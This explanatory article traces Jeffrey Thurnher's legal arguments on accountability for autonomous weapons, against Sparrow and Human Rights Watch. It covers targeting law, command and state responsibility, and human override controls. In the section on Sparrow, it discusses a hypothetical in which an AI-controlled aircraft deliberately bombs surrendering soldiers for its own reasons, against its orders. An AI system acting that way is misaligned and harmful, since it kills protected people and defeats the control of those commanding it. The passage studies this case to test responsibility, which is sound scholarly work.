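# Jeffrey S. Thurnher and the dispute over accountability for autonomous weapons

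## What is the dispute over accountability for autonomous weapons?

The dispute over accountability for autonomous weapons is about who is responsible when a weapon that chooses its own targets kills civilians unlawfully. After an unlawful killing with a rifle or a guided bomb, investigators can start from the person who picked the target. With an autonomous weapon, someone programmed it and someone deployed it, but nobody picked that particular target. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch and other critics argue that in some of these cases no one can fairly be held responsible. This alleged problem is called the accountability gap. Jeffrey S. Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, has argued since 2012 that armed forces can use autonomous weapons lawfully and that no such gap disqualifies them.

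The two sides often use the same words for different things, so the terms need fixing first.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Thurnher takes his definition from the US Department of Defense. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, describes a weapon that, after someone has switched it on, "can select and engage targets" with no more input from a human operator. To engage a target is to attack it. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, adopt this wording and put the crux of full autonomy in the capacity to identify, target and attack a person or object with no human taking part. (Michael Schmitt then chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, where Thurnher taught.)

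The department's wording covers more than the weapons in dispute, because it includes systems that attack by themselves while a human watches. Human Rights Watch and the department both classify weapons by the human's role, and their categories roughly match.

| Human Rights Watch | Defense Department | What the human does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or the category of target | A "fire and forget" missile |
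| On the loop | Human-supervised autonomous | Monitors the system and can override it | Patriot, Aegis, Iron Dome |
| Out of the loop | Fully autonomous | Programs and launches it, then need take no further part | None in US service in 2013 |

A "fire and forget" missile resembles an autonomous weapon in that it flies to its target with no human involvement after release, but a pilot identifies the target before the missile locks on to it. Patriot on land, Aegis at sea and Israel's Iron Dome defend against incoming missiles or rockets that may leave only seconds to respond. According to Schmitt and Thurnher, the only substantive difference between these systems and a fully autonomous one is that a human with the power to override them is carefully monitoring them. That difference is small, and how much it matters depends on whether the human has the time and information to use the override.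 In *No One at the Controls*, Thurnher (2012) similarly wrote that human approval of risky strikes would not be real oversight if the operator were merely a rubber stamp.

The dispute is over fully autonomous weapons, the last row of the table. Human Rights Watch did not propose to ban supervised or semi-autonomous systems. As far as anyone knew, no fully autonomous weapons existed in 2013, and Schmitt and Thurnher called a ban premature partly because none had gone beyond the design stage. Both sides were therefore arguing about hypothetical cases, without any actual strikes or trials to examine.

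### Unlawful weapons and unlawful attacks

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, is the set of international rules on how parties may fight a war. Much of the relevant law is in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined the Protocol but accepts most of its rules on attacks as customary law, which binds all states.

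In *The Law That Applies to Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a short briefing for the American Society of International Law, Thurnher (2013) divides the rules into weapons law and targeting law. Weapons law determines whether a weapon is unlawful in itself. A weapon is unlawful if no one can aim it at a specific military target, or if it causes suffering that serves no military purpose, as a warhead filled with glass would. Schmitt and Thurnher add weapons whose effects no one can contain, such as a contagious disease. Before fielding a new weapon, a state must review it against these rules. The review covers the weapon's intended use, not every possible misuse.

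Targeting law governs how people use a weapon that is lawful in itself. A rifle is lawful, but shooting a prisoner with it is a crime. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of the SCUD, an inaccurate missile that Iraq launched in the Gulf War of 1990–91. A force could lawfully use it against troops in open desert. Using it against a city was unlawful, even if the city contained military targets, because the missile was too inaccurate to hit any of them reliably. By their reasoning, an autonomous weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian is likewise not unlawful in itself, provided that it is intended for use where there are no civilians and its users can keep it there. A weapon equally unable to tell them apart, but built for use against people in cities, would be unlawful in itself.

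Three rules of targeting law come up throughout the debate:

- Distinction requires an attacker to tell civilians from combatants, and civilian from military objects, and to direct attacks only at the military ones.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm to be expected would be excessive in relation to the military advantage anticipated.
- Precautions in attack oblige the attacker to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians.

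Thurnher acknowledged that distinction, proportionality and precautions would all be difficult for a machine. He thought a modest ability to distinguish military targets from civilians might be enough underwater, in a desert or in Korea's Demilitarized Zone, while even the best sensors might not be enough in a city or a counterinsurgency. For proportionality, a system would need to estimate the civilian harm and compare it with a value that humans had assigned to the target beforehand, and that value can change quickly during a battle. Deciding whether every feasible precaution has been taken is a value judgement, and he expected it to be among the hardest problems.

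Civilian deaths alone do not make a strike unlawful. The proportionality rule applies to what the attacker could reasonably expect when deciding to strike. Schmitt and Thurnher give the example of an attacker who reasonably expects five incidental deaths, which would not be excessive, but whose strike unpredictably causes fifteen. That attacker has not broken the rule. So some terrible outcomes fall outside the dispute among lawyers, because there is no violation for anyone to answer for.

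### Who can be responsible, and in what sense

Suppose an army sends an autonomous aircraft to destroy tanks in a border district, but the aircraft instead destroys a line of lorries carrying families. If the attack was a violation, several kinds of legal responsibility might follow, which differ in who can be held responsible and what must be proved.

Individual criminal responsibility is a person's liability to be tried and punished for a war crime. A prosecutor must show both what the accused did and the mental element, the state of mind that the crime requires. Depending on the crime and the court, that may be intent, knowledge or some form of recklessness. An operator who released the aircraft in order to kill the families plainly had a guilty mind, while one who had good reason to expect only tanks did not. The argument over autonomous weapons is often about a third kind of operator,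 who saw a risk to civilians and went ahead anyway. Obeying an order does not always protect such an operator, since a subordinate must refuse an order that is manifestly unlawful.

A commander who orders a war crime is criminally liable for the order. Command responsibility also makes a superior criminally liable for crimes by subordinates that the superior knew of, or should have known of, and failed to prevent or punish. A general who played no part in planning an unlawful strike could be guilty under this doctrine for ignoring a warning beforehand or covering up the crime afterwards. The doctrine applies only if a subordinate committed a crime.

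State responsibility is a state's duty to answer for breaches by its armed forces and make reparation, for instance by paying compensation. It carries no prison sentence, and a claimant generally does not have to prove that any particular soldier had a guilty mind. A government might therefore owe reparation for the lorries even if no court could convict any member of its forces. The two camps disagree, among other things, about whether this is enough accountability.

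Moral responsibility is a separate matter from legal liability. Sparrow asks whether it would be just to blame or punish a given person for what the machine did, while Thurnher asks whether anyone is liable under existing law. A court might have the legal power to convict a commander whom it would be unfair to blame, so proving that it has this power would not answer Sparrow's objection. Nor does a case in which nobody deserves blame by itself make the weapon illegal. Human Rights Watch's 2012 report, as Schmitt and Thurnher quote it, found no "fair and effective way to assign legal responsibility" for what fully autonomous weapons do. That claim is partly about law, which is Thurnher's subject, but citing the war crimes statutes cannot settle whether an assignment of responsibility is fair. Thurnher ended the 2013 briefing by urging international lawyers to separate purely legal arguments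 from those of policy, morality or ethics.

### Thurnher's writings and the order of events

Thurnher wrote as a judge advocate, a uniformed lawyer in the US military. He was a major on the Naval War College's international law faculty when his first article on the subject appeared in 2012, and a lieutenant colonel by May 2013. By 2018 he was at the International and Operational Law Department of the Army's Office of the Judge Advocate General. His publications from 2013 on state that the views are his own and not the Defense Department's, so they are evidence of how one well-placed military lawyer reasoned rather than of US policy.

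His writings on autonomous weapons run from 2012 to at least 2018, and only some of them deal with accountability. Set among the other main events, they fall in this order:

- 2007: Sparrow published the moral argument that no one could justly answer for certain acts of an autonomous weapon.
- October 2012: Thurnher's first article, *No One at the Controls*, came out in *Joint Force Quarterly*, a US military journal. It discusses accountability briefly, as one of four objections to the weapons.
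- November 2012: Human Rights Watch, with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, released *Losing Humanity*, which called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. The Defense Department issued Directive 3000.09 a few days later.
- 18 January 2013: Thurnher's briefing for the American Society of International Law appeared. It covers weapons law and targeting law and does not take up accountability.
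- February 2013: Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL*, replied to Human Rights Watch.
- April 2013: Christof Heyns, the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, recommended a moratorium on the weapons until states could agree on rules for them.
- 22 May 2013: The *Harvard National Security Journal* posted the joint article by Schmitt and Thurnher, which has a section of its own on accountability.
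- 2014: Thurnher published a book chapter with a section on responsibility.
- 2015: Human Rights Watch devoted a whole report, *Mind the Gap*, to accountability. In the same year Thurnher (2015), in *Means and Methods of the Future*, a chapter whose printed volume bears the date 2016, turned to targeting. Its abstract names doubt about targets and subjective judgement as the main themes.
- 2018: Thurnher (2018), in *Feasible Precautions in Attack and Autonomous Weapons*, examined the precautions rule. The abstract does not mention accountability, and the chapter's references include *Losing Humanity* but not *Mind the Gap*.

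*Readings*, a note by the law professor Anderson (2013) recommending Thurnher's work, dates the first article to October 2012, a month before *Losing Humanity*, so the article cannot be a reply to that report. The accountability objection that Thurnher answers in it comes from a 2011 article by Darren Stewart, published in the Naval War College's own series of international law studies.

By May 2013 Thurnher faced a new opponent and gave a different answer. The 2012 article relies mainly on the responsibility of the state, while the joint article relies mainly on that of the people who program the weapon, those who launch it, and their commanders. Schmitt may be behind part of the change, since the joint article draws on his February reply. But Thurnher also holds operators and commanders responsible in the 2014 chapter, which he wrote alone, so by then he held this position himself.

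Diplomats have since adopted language close to his later view. In 2019, the states in the United Nations talks on these weapons agreed that "human responsibility" for decisions on the use of force "must be retained", according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2021). That wording commits them to keeping a human responsible but does not specify which human, or whether the responsibility is criminal.

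The dispute now also concerns the evidence that machines can supply. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a Defense Department institute in Hawaii, responds to the worry that opaque algorithms hide who is to blame. It argues that human decisions under fire have always been opaque, and that an AI system that logs the information considered and the options rejected could make a commander easier to hold to account. Such a log would help a court establish what the commander knew, but it would not show a guilty mind if the commander had none.

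## Why did Sparrow and Human Rights Watch say that no one could be held responsible?

Sparrow's original objection rests on a case in which everyone already knows what happened, so better records would not answer it. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagined an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. The aircraft makes no targeting error, and its orders are clear. It has reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the bombing will frighten other enemy troops, but they do not justify the attack. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asked whom, if anyone, we should try in the pilot's place.

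### Sparrow's argument

Written out as premises and a conclusion, his argument runs:

1. Fighting a just war requires that someone can justly answer for the deaths in it. A weapon that typically makes this impossible is wrong to use.
2. When an autonomous weapon does what would normally be a war crime, the candidates are its programmer, the commanding officer who sent it and the machine itself.
3. The programmer cannot fairly answer for choices that he or she could neither predict nor control.
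4. The commanding officer did not control the machine's choices either, and so cannot fairly answer for them.
5. The machine cannot answer for them, because nothing we did to it would count as punishment.
6. Therefore it is wrong to use autonomous weapons in war.

The first premise comes from just war theory, the philosophical tradition on when and how people may fight. Sparrow's main reason for it is respect for the enemy. He argued that if nobody is answerable for the decision to kill a soldier, we treat that soldier like vermin, and that we also owe the soldier's relatives an account of who was responsible and why. He added a practical reason, that prosecutions for war crimes become pointless if no one can identify the culprits, with disastrous effects on how people fight. He meant both moral and legal responsibility, which Thurnher later insisted on separating.

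Sparrow would blame the programmers if they had been negligent. Otherwise, he thought they had two defences. First, they may have warned the buyer that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever deploys it anyway takes on the responsibility. Second, a machine that learns from experience may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thought that blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

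The commanding officer is a more natural candidate, and the one armed forces prefer. An artillery officer knows that shells sometimes land off target, accepts that risk by firing, and is responsible if they kill the wrong people. Sparrow conceded that the same reasoning might apply to autonomous weapons if autonomy meant only unpredictability. But armies want smart weapons because they expect them to be more reliable than shells, so he thought autonomy had to mean something more than that. On his account, an autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, and its orders influence the choice but don't determine it. Holding the officer responsible would therefore mean blaming the officer for a decision the weapon made.

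Sparrow held that punishment must make the offender suffer in a way that could move us to sympathy. For a machine to be punished, we would have to feel that we owed it amends if we had punished the wrong one. An army could dismantle a robot or restrict its programming, but he found it hard to imagine the robot suffering as a result. A machine that could suffer in that way would be a moral person, so its loss in battle would matter as much as a soldier's, which would defeat the purpose of sending machines instead of people.

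Sparrow argued that a machine could be independent enough to relieve the officer of responsibility but not independent enough to bear any itself. He compared it to a child soldier, who makes real decisions that the adults in command do not control, yet does not understand the moral side of killing well enough to deserve punishment. He expected autonomous weapons to fall between a tool and a responsible person in the same way. An army that used them would have to either hold nobody responsible for some wrongful deaths or punish officers for acts they did not control, and he thought both would be unjust.

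Sparrow granted that requiring a human to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a time. But he expected armies to drop the requirement because combat is fast and communications are vulnerable.

### How autonomous the machine has to be

The argument for excusing the programmer and the officer depends on the machine making decisions that are truly its own. This standard is much higher than the Defense Department's definition, which Thurnher uses. The machine Sparrow describes acts for reasons that depend on its own "desires", "beliefs" and "values", and it revises its beliefs as it learns. Sparrow wrote that weapons that merely find their way to a target unaided raise no ethical questions beyond those raised by other long-range weapons.

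The difference matters more now that some of these weapons exist. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) gives the example of the Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps selected in July 2026. The Bullfrog detects and tracks aerial threats such as drones and automatically aims firearms at them. That description doesn't suggest a machine with ends of its own. If a Bullfrog killed a bystander, then by Sparrow's own reasoning the officer who deployed it would be responsible, like the artillery officer.

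A weapon that learns is a harder case, since its behaviour may surprise everyone. But an officer who knew it might act unpredictably is not excused when it does, as the artillery example shows. The officer escapes responsibility only if the choice belongs to the machine in some stronger sense than unpredictability. Sparrow did not explain that sense, and wrote that the nature of the machine's power to choose otherwise "must remain somewhat mysterious".

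Sparrow's bombing case has a related weakness. In a note, he allowed that the machine's reasons might be only the output of an algorithm that weighs factors such as friendly casualties and enemy morale. If so, someone chose those factors and failed to stop the machine from attacking people who surrender. That looks like the kind of negligence he would blame on a programmer.

Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, turned this doubt into a dilemma. If the weapon is a moral agent, it bears responsibility itself, in proportion to its autonomy. If it is not, responsibility falls on the people who built and used it, to the extent that they knew or should have known of the harm and could have acted otherwise. If nobody could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident like any other equipment failure. The argument is incomplete, because children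 are agents to some degree without being fully responsible, and Robillard does not rule out that a machine could be in the same position.

The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that such partial agents exist, but argue that people who arm them can be responsible for their killings. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2015), they discuss two ten-year-old boys who abducted and killed a toddler in Britain in 1993. They say that no one was fully responsible for the death if the boys' parents could not have foreseen it. By contrast, Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in central Africa and made them fight. Kony is responsible for the killings these children committed, because he armed them and led them into operations where unjust killing was the likely result. Even when a task is legitimate, it is negligent to give it to someone who is not competent to do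 it. By the same reasoning, the officers and politicians who deploy a nearly autonomous robot are responsible for its unjust killings.

This works well where the users had reason to expect trouble, but is less convincing where they had none. If a general sends out a robot after thorough testing, in conditions where it has never failed, and it bombs surrendering troops, the general has not obviously been negligent. For such cases, Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, which a person of high enough standing would accept in advance. Because the officer would have volunteered, holding them responsible might no longer be unfair, but they would still lack the guilty mind that a criminal conviction requires.

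### Deaths for which nobody is to blame

Simpson and Müller deal with the careful general by rejecting Sparrow's first premise. If engineers build a bridge to a sensible standard and a flood expected once in 300 years brings it down, people die and nobody is at fault. Simpson and Müller use the term "tolerance level" for how reliable a system ought to be. Commanders who use a robot outside its set limits are to blame for the resulting deaths, as are engineers who build one below the standard and governments that fail to regulate. But if the best achievable robots still attacked one non-combatant for every 100 combatants, it could be permissible to use them, and nobody would be to blame for the non-combatants' deaths.

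Unlike travellers who choose to cross a bridge, civilians do not choose to live among armed robots. Simpson and Müller respond by comparing the robots to a dam. The villagers below it face a new risk, that the dam will burst, but they are still better off if it protects them from floods that were more likely to kill them. Simpson and Müller therefore require that the robots expose the enemy's civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as the technology allows. They leave open the factual question of whether robots could meet the first condition in most kinds of fighting.

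Examples from ordinary war support their main point. Soldiers kill civilians through reasonable mistakes and faulty equipment, and few people conclude from this alone that the whole war was unjust. Sparrow had anticipated the objection and accepted that there are accidents for which no one could justly be held responsible, calling them regrettable failures to live up to the principles of justice in war. He objected to weapons whose nature makes it "typically impossible" to hold individuals responsible. That premise is more plausible than one about every death, but it depends on wrongful deaths from autonomous weapons usually having no culpable person behind them, which nobody could have established in 2007. If most of these deaths came from careless deployment or bad design, the premise would give no reason to condemn the weapons.

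### Sparrow's later position

Sparrow has since given the responsibility argument a smaller role. In *Robots and respect* (2016), he defined an autonomous weapon as one that can identify possible targets and choose which to attack without human oversight. He added that it must be complex enough to leave some uncertainty about what it will attack, and why, even when it works perfectly. He noted that the first part matches the Defense Department's definition.

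Sparrow wrote that the argument about responsibility was controversial for such weapons, and that he suspected it depended on a "richer and more demanding" idea of autonomy. He said that some weapons then under development seemed likely to have no agency at all, and arguably just transmitted the intentions of whoever commanded their use. Sparrow thus conceded a good deal to Thurnher, whose claims concern weapons that meet the department's definition, but he did not withdraw the argument as it applied to more sophisticated machines.

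Sparrow still wanted a ban, but he now based his case on respect. Drawing on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, he argued that even in war we must treat the people we kill as persons, and that sending a robot to kill them expresses a profound disrespect for human life. He admitted that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention, as it does in the treatment of corpses. Simpson and Müller had already objected that people's sense of disrespect fades as a technology becomes familiar, citing artillery. The argument from respect is separate from the one about accountability, because it would apply even to a lawful strike for which a named officer took full responsibility.

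### Human Rights Watch's case for a treaty

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) draws on Sparrow in its chapter on accountability, but does so to support a call for a treaty ban. The organisation also wanted a ban because it doubted that machines could obey the rules of distinction and proportionality, and because it feared the loss of human compassion as a check on killing. While Sparrow had asked what justice requires of those who fight, Human Rights Watch asked whether the law would in practice deter future harm to civilians and give victims a sense of retribution.

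Human Rights Watch conceded that a commander who knew the weapon might attack civilians unlawfully, and recklessly deployed it anyway, would probably be liable under command responsibility. Otherwise it saw no way to convict the commander, who might be unable to foresee the danger before launch or to reprogram the weapon in the field, and could not effectively punish the weapon afterwards.

Programmers could not predict every decision the weapon would make in a complex battle. Human Rights Watch also read the law as holding programmers liable only if they caused the unlawful act intentionally, so an honest coding error would leave nobody liable. It did not explain why recklessness should be enough to convict a commander but not a programmer.

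Human Rights Watch, unlike Sparrow, considered the manufacturer separately. Some writers had suggested product liability, under which the maker of a defective product pays for the harm it causes. Human Rights Watch objected that weapons makers are not usually liable for how armies use their products, especially if they have disclosed the risks. It thought companies were very unlikely to sell weapons if that made them liable for every unlawful use. Victims would also have to bring the claim themselves, and civilians left poor and displaced by war would find it very hard to sue a manufacturer in a foreign court.

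Finally, an army could destroy or reprogram the robot, but Human Rights Watch doubted that reprogramming would satisfy victims. The threat of punishment would also not affect the robot's decisions unless the robot understood it.

The argument about deterrence is weaker than it looks. Human Rights Watch complained that punishing people would not deter the robots themselves, but the law only has to influence the people who build, test and launch the weapon, as it does with artillery shells. The prospect of prosecution for recklessness gives commanders a reason to be careful. The argument about victims is stronger, since no one would go to prison if an unforeseeable fault killed a family's relatives, although the same would be true of such a fault in a guided bomb.

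Neither Sparrow nor Human Rights Watch included the state among those who might be held responsible. The omission is striking in *Losing Humanity*, which cites, on other points, an article published a month earlier in which Thurnher relied mainly on state responsibility. Human Rights Watch's legal case therefore shows at most that no individual would be punished for some unlawful killings. Justifying a ban also requires judging that this is worse than what the weapons might prevent, and Human Rights Watch relied on its other objections to support that judgement. The proposed treaty would also cover some weapons that are supervised only in name, such as a swarm of dozens of aircraft under a single operator who could not properly oversee them.

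Schieman lists Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, among the writers with arguments like Sparrow's. Heyns (2013), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, raised both moral and legal concerns. He warned of a potential "vacuum of moral responsibility", a phrase that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2013) quoted in its synopsis. According to UNA-UK, a British association that supports the United Nations, he also wrote that deploying the weapons might be unacceptable because "no adequate system of legal accountability can be devised". He asked only for a moratorium. When states discussed his report in May 2013, the United Kingdom replied that the existing rules were sufficient and that it did not support a ban.

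## How did Thurnher answer the critics?

Thurnher first answered, in 2012, that the state is responsible for an unlawful strike. By 2013 he held that individuals are responsible. He kept this position in 2014 but accepted that the law might need further development.

### State responsibility in the 2012 article

In *No One at the Controls*, Thurnher replied to critics who thought autonomous weapons illegal because nobody would be accountable for their breaches. These critics appealed to a "visceral human desire" to find someone accountable. He granted that people may feel this need but denied that the law reflects it. The law of armed conflict, he wrote, "does not require that a human be held personally accountable" for mistakes or violations on the battlefield. International law does require that a state not absolve itself of liability for a grave breach, the Geneva Conventions' term for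 the worst war crimes, such as the wilful killing of prisoners. He concluded that the state would probably be responsible for any breach involving an autonomous weapon. He compared this to a sophisticated mine that explodes wrongly and injures a civilian. The state is already responsible for that injury, and the lack of an accountable individual does not make the mine an unlawful weapon.

This answers the claim that the weapons are illegal, because weapons law does not require that a court be able to punish someone for every misuse. But Thurnher's sentence about personal accountability is too broad. The Geneva Conventions oblige states to search for people suspected of committing or ordering grave breaches and to bring them to trial. So the law does require personal accountability when there is a guilty person, although there may not be one behind every violation.

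The comparison with a mine is also imperfect, because a mine that explodes wrongly has malfunctioned, but the aircraft in Sparrow's example worked properly and killed surrendering soldiers anyway.

### The advice to commanders

Thurnher expected most uses of the weapons to be lawful, but he still advised "prudent" commanders to add controls. These would increase accountability, he wrote, and protect commanders and their units from violations of the law. He recommended the following:

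- Commanders should make sure that the weapon carries the latest rules of engagement, the orders on when a force may fire, along with any limits their own government has set. If they cannot update it during a mission, which is a particular problem underwater, they should be able to recall and reprogram it quickly.
- They should send it where few civilians are likely to be, or against targets valuable enough to justify some civilian harm, for which they can fix a limit in advance.
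- They should use it mainly in high-intensity wars against a declared enemy force, whose members are lawful targets because of who they are. It is less suitable for counterinsurgency, where the right to fire more often depends on what a person is doing. They may also want to restrict it in emergencies when the target is not on a preset list.
- They should be able to shut it down or recall it at once. They should also make it ask a human before any attack that it expects to exceed the limit on civilian harm. That human needs a clear picture of the situation and enough support to decide quickly, or else becomes the rubber stamp that Thurnher warned against.

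The controls matter for responsibility because each one is a human decision that an investigator can examine afterwards. A commander who sent the weapon into a crowded town with out-of-date rules could hardly claim that the deaths were unforeseeable. The advice also suggests that Thurnher already thought commanders might be liable, since otherwise they would have needed less protection. But he presented it as prudent rather than legally required, so a commander who ignored it would not necessarily have broken the law.

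The override is the least dependable of these controls because it would be most likely to fail in the conditions where armies most want autonomous weapons. Thurnher wanted these weapons partly because an enemy can jam the link between a remotely controlled aircraft and its operator, and partly because future battles may be too fast for human controllers. But a commander cannot recall a weapon over a jammed link, and an operator with two seconds to respond cannot properly weigh an attack.

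### Schmitt's part in the 2013 answer

In May 2013, Schmitt and Thurnher wrote that Human Rights Watch's claim about accountability rested on a "false premise". They argued that a human can still be responsible for what the weapon does even if no human controls a particular attack.

Schmitt had made this argument first. In February, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (Schmitt, 2013) used the phrase "false premise" in a section on accountability that the joint article repeats almost word for word. Thurnher had already cited the piece as forthcoming in his January briefing.

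The joint article goes further than Schmitt's reply. In February, Schmitt wrote that a human must decide how to program the system, and the joint article adds "and when to launch it". It also adds a paragraph clearing designers of most liability, and the conclusion that "humans will always be accountable" for the use of the weapons. The two men did not say which of them wrote these additions. The point about launching is the most important, because they expected the launch to be the last human decision in most cases.

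### How people make the decisions in advance

Schmitt and Thurnher explained the human role most fully in reply to an objection about the weapons' legality. Critics such as the law professor Markus Wagner had argued that targeting law requires subjective judgements, such as whether civilian harm is excessive, and that machines cannot make them. Schmitt and Thurnher agreed that machines were unlikely to make such judgements in the foreseeable future, but argued that people would still make them, only earlier than they do now.

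The process starts with programming. Someone decides what should count for and against an attack, gives each factor a value, and sets a threshold beyond which the weapon must hold its fire. For example, the estimated chance that a figure is a combatant falls if the sensors detect that it is small enough to be a child, and rises if it fires a weapon. Depending on the system, a person sets the threshold during development, just before launch, or remotely during the mission. Schmitt and Thurnher admitted that writing software to measure doubt precisely would be very hard. As a rule of thumb, they proposed that the weapon should hold fire whenever a reasonable human attacker with the same information would.

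The programmers of the aircraft sent to destroy tanks in a border district might let it attack only if its software calculates at least a 95 per cent chance that a vehicle is a tank and estimates that the attack would kill no more than two civilians. The aircraft compares its readings with those limits in flight, but a person has already judged that 95 per cent is certain enough and that two deaths would not be excessive for one tank. Schmitt and Thurnher compared such limits to rules of engagement, which are often stricter than the law.

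They thought the decisive moment was the order to launch. The commander who gives it must understand the weapon's range, its accuracy, the blast radius of its munitions and the values programmed into it. Ideally the commander could adjust those values to suit the mission. If not, the commander must decide whether the weapon will act lawfully in that place with the values it has.

The legal question is then whether the decision to launch was reasonable. Schmitt and Thurnher listed questions an investigator might ask. How many of the relevant factors could the weapon assess, and how accurately? Was the situation stable or changing? Did the thresholds suit the surroundings and allow for the amount of doubt?

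A human can sometimes reconsider an attack with an ordinary weapon up to the moment of impact, but an autonomous weapon's settings are usually final once it has been launched or has passed out of contact. Commanders who send weapons underwater, or into areas where the enemy jams communications, should expect the launch to be their last chance to adjust anything. The longer a weapon operates after the last human input, the more likely it is to do something the commander did not anticipate, and the harder it becomes to defend the launch as reasonable. Suppose two weeks of surveillance have shown only military vehicles on the road in the border district. That is a good guide for an attack within the hour. If the aircraft keeps searching for three days, the fighting may have driven families onto the road in lorries, and a reasonable commander would have considered that possibility.

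Under this account, a court could examine the decisions of identifiable people, which is more than Sparrow or Human Rights Watch allowed. But the reasonableness standard tests whether the attack was lawful. An unreasonable decision is not always a war crime, because a prosecutor would also have to prove the mental element to convict the commander.

### Who could be guilty of a crime

The section on accountability sets out several ways in which a person could be guilty:

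| Person | What would make them liable |
|---|---|
| Programmer | Programming the weapon to do things that amount to war crimes |
| Operator | Using a weapon that cannot tell civilians from combatants in an area where the two mix |
| Superior who ordered the attack | Giving the order |
| Superior who did not order it | Knowing of the crime and failing to stop it, or learning of it later and failing to hold anyone to account |
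| Designer | Designing the weapon specifically to commit a war crime |

Schmitt and Thurnher thought an operator was much more likely to misuse an autonomous weapon than a programmer was to deliberately program it to commit crimes. An operator who misuses the weapon commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack, which strikes civilians and combatants without distinction, even though the weapon itself might be lawful elsewhere, such as in a desert.

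The argument about operators is stronger than the phrase "false premise" suggests, because it changes who counts as the attacker. Human Rights Watch had relied mainly on command responsibility, which treats the machine rather like a subordinate, and had objected that a commander cannot effectively punish a machine. Schmitt and Thurnher treated the machine as a weapon and its operator as the attacker. Command responsibility then applies to the operator's human superiors, who can discipline the operator in the usual way, so nobody needs to punish the machine.

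They were less consistent about what a superior has to know. If someone programmed the weapon to commit crimes, they would hold liable any superior who knew "or should have known" and did nothing. For cases where an operator misuses the weapon, they mentioned only a superior who knew the attack was coming. They gave no reason for the difference, and the ordinary rule on command responsibility covers both.

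The treatment of designers is harder to defend. Schmitt and Thurnher called it "spurious" to suggest that designers might answer for war crimes, unless they had specifically designed the system to commit one. In their view, only people who knowingly use the weapon, and their superiors, could be liable. But if the operator cannot adjust the thresholds, the weapon's developers set them and so, on Schmitt and Thurnher's own account, make some of the judgements that targeting law requires. If they do so carelessly, they face no criminal liability, and the commander must answer for using a weapon with the wrong settings. That is fair if the commander could have discovered the problem, but much less so if the error was deep in the software. Human Rights Watch had also concluded that careless programmers would escape liability, and counted this as part of the accountability gap.

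### Whether the two answers conflict

In 2012 Thurnher defended autonomous weapons even on the assumption that there might be no human to hold accountable. In 2013 he and Schmitt wrote that there would always be one. If "always" means after every unlawful strike, they ruled out a case he had earlier allowed for.

But their sentence can be read more narrowly. They wrote that humans will always be accountable "for the employment of" the weapons, and added that recklessness or criminal misuse would lead to accountability through the existing war crimes mechanisms. On this reading, someone is always answerable for the decision to use the weapon, but is guilty of a crime only if the decision was bad enough.

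The 2012 and 2013 answers can then be combined. Courts can convict individuals who were culpable in programming or using the weapon, and the state is responsible for the breach even if no individual was culpable. Thurnher did not combine them in either article. The 2012 article mentions no way to convict an individual, and the 2013 article's accountability section does not mention state responsibility. The combined position is more modest than the 2013 article's language, because it accepts that some violations may have no guilty individual. Critics who want an individual to answer for every unlawful killing would say that this concedes their point.

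### The 2014 chapter and after

In his 2014 chapter, Thurnher discusses responsibility in a section on whether autonomous weapons expose "legal lacunae", or gaps in the law. He named responsibility and subjective judgement in targeting as two areas that might need further development once the weapons were in use. He was still working on the chapter in late June 2013, about a month after the joint article appeared, so the chapter's greater caution does not reflect earlier thinking.

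He still rejected the critics' conclusion because, he argued, they overlooked how fully human commanders take part in targeting. He called two cases relatively straightforward: deliberately programming a weapon to commit crimes, and using a weapon that cannot distinguish civilians where civilians are likely to be. Here he applied "knew or should have known" to superiors in both cases, which removes the inconsistency in the joint article. He did not repeat the paragraph about designers.

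Thurnher called other cases more complex. He wrote that humans "can be" responsible for how they program and deploy the weapon, and for the targeting judgements behind the strike. Both the decision to deploy the weapon in the circumstances and the expected time between launch and strike would have to be reasonable. He then conceded that a "new, broader way of looking at the problem" might be necessary.

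The joint article had used reasonableness to test whether an attack was lawful. Thurnher brought it into his discussion of responsibility, and so seemed to hold commanders responsible for carelessness even if they did not know they were using the weapon unlawfully. But he did not say whether he meant criminal responsibility. If he did, he was going beyond most of the law on war crimes, which usually requires something worse than carelessness. If he meant a looser kind, such as military discipline, his chapter is no answer to critics who want trials. He also did not explain what the broader approach would be. Still, he confidently concluded that recklessness or criminal misuse would trigger the existing mechanisms for war crimes.

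Thurnher's two later chapters, in volumes dated 2016 and 2018, concern what the human attacker must decide before a strike. In the second, he concluded that many uses of autonomous weapons would probably be lawful. He did not list accountability as a theme of either chapter.

### Directive 3000.09

Schmitt and Thurnher cited the Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), to show that the United States accepted individual accountability. Under the policy, people who authorise, direct or operate such weapons "must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war", and must also follow applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement.

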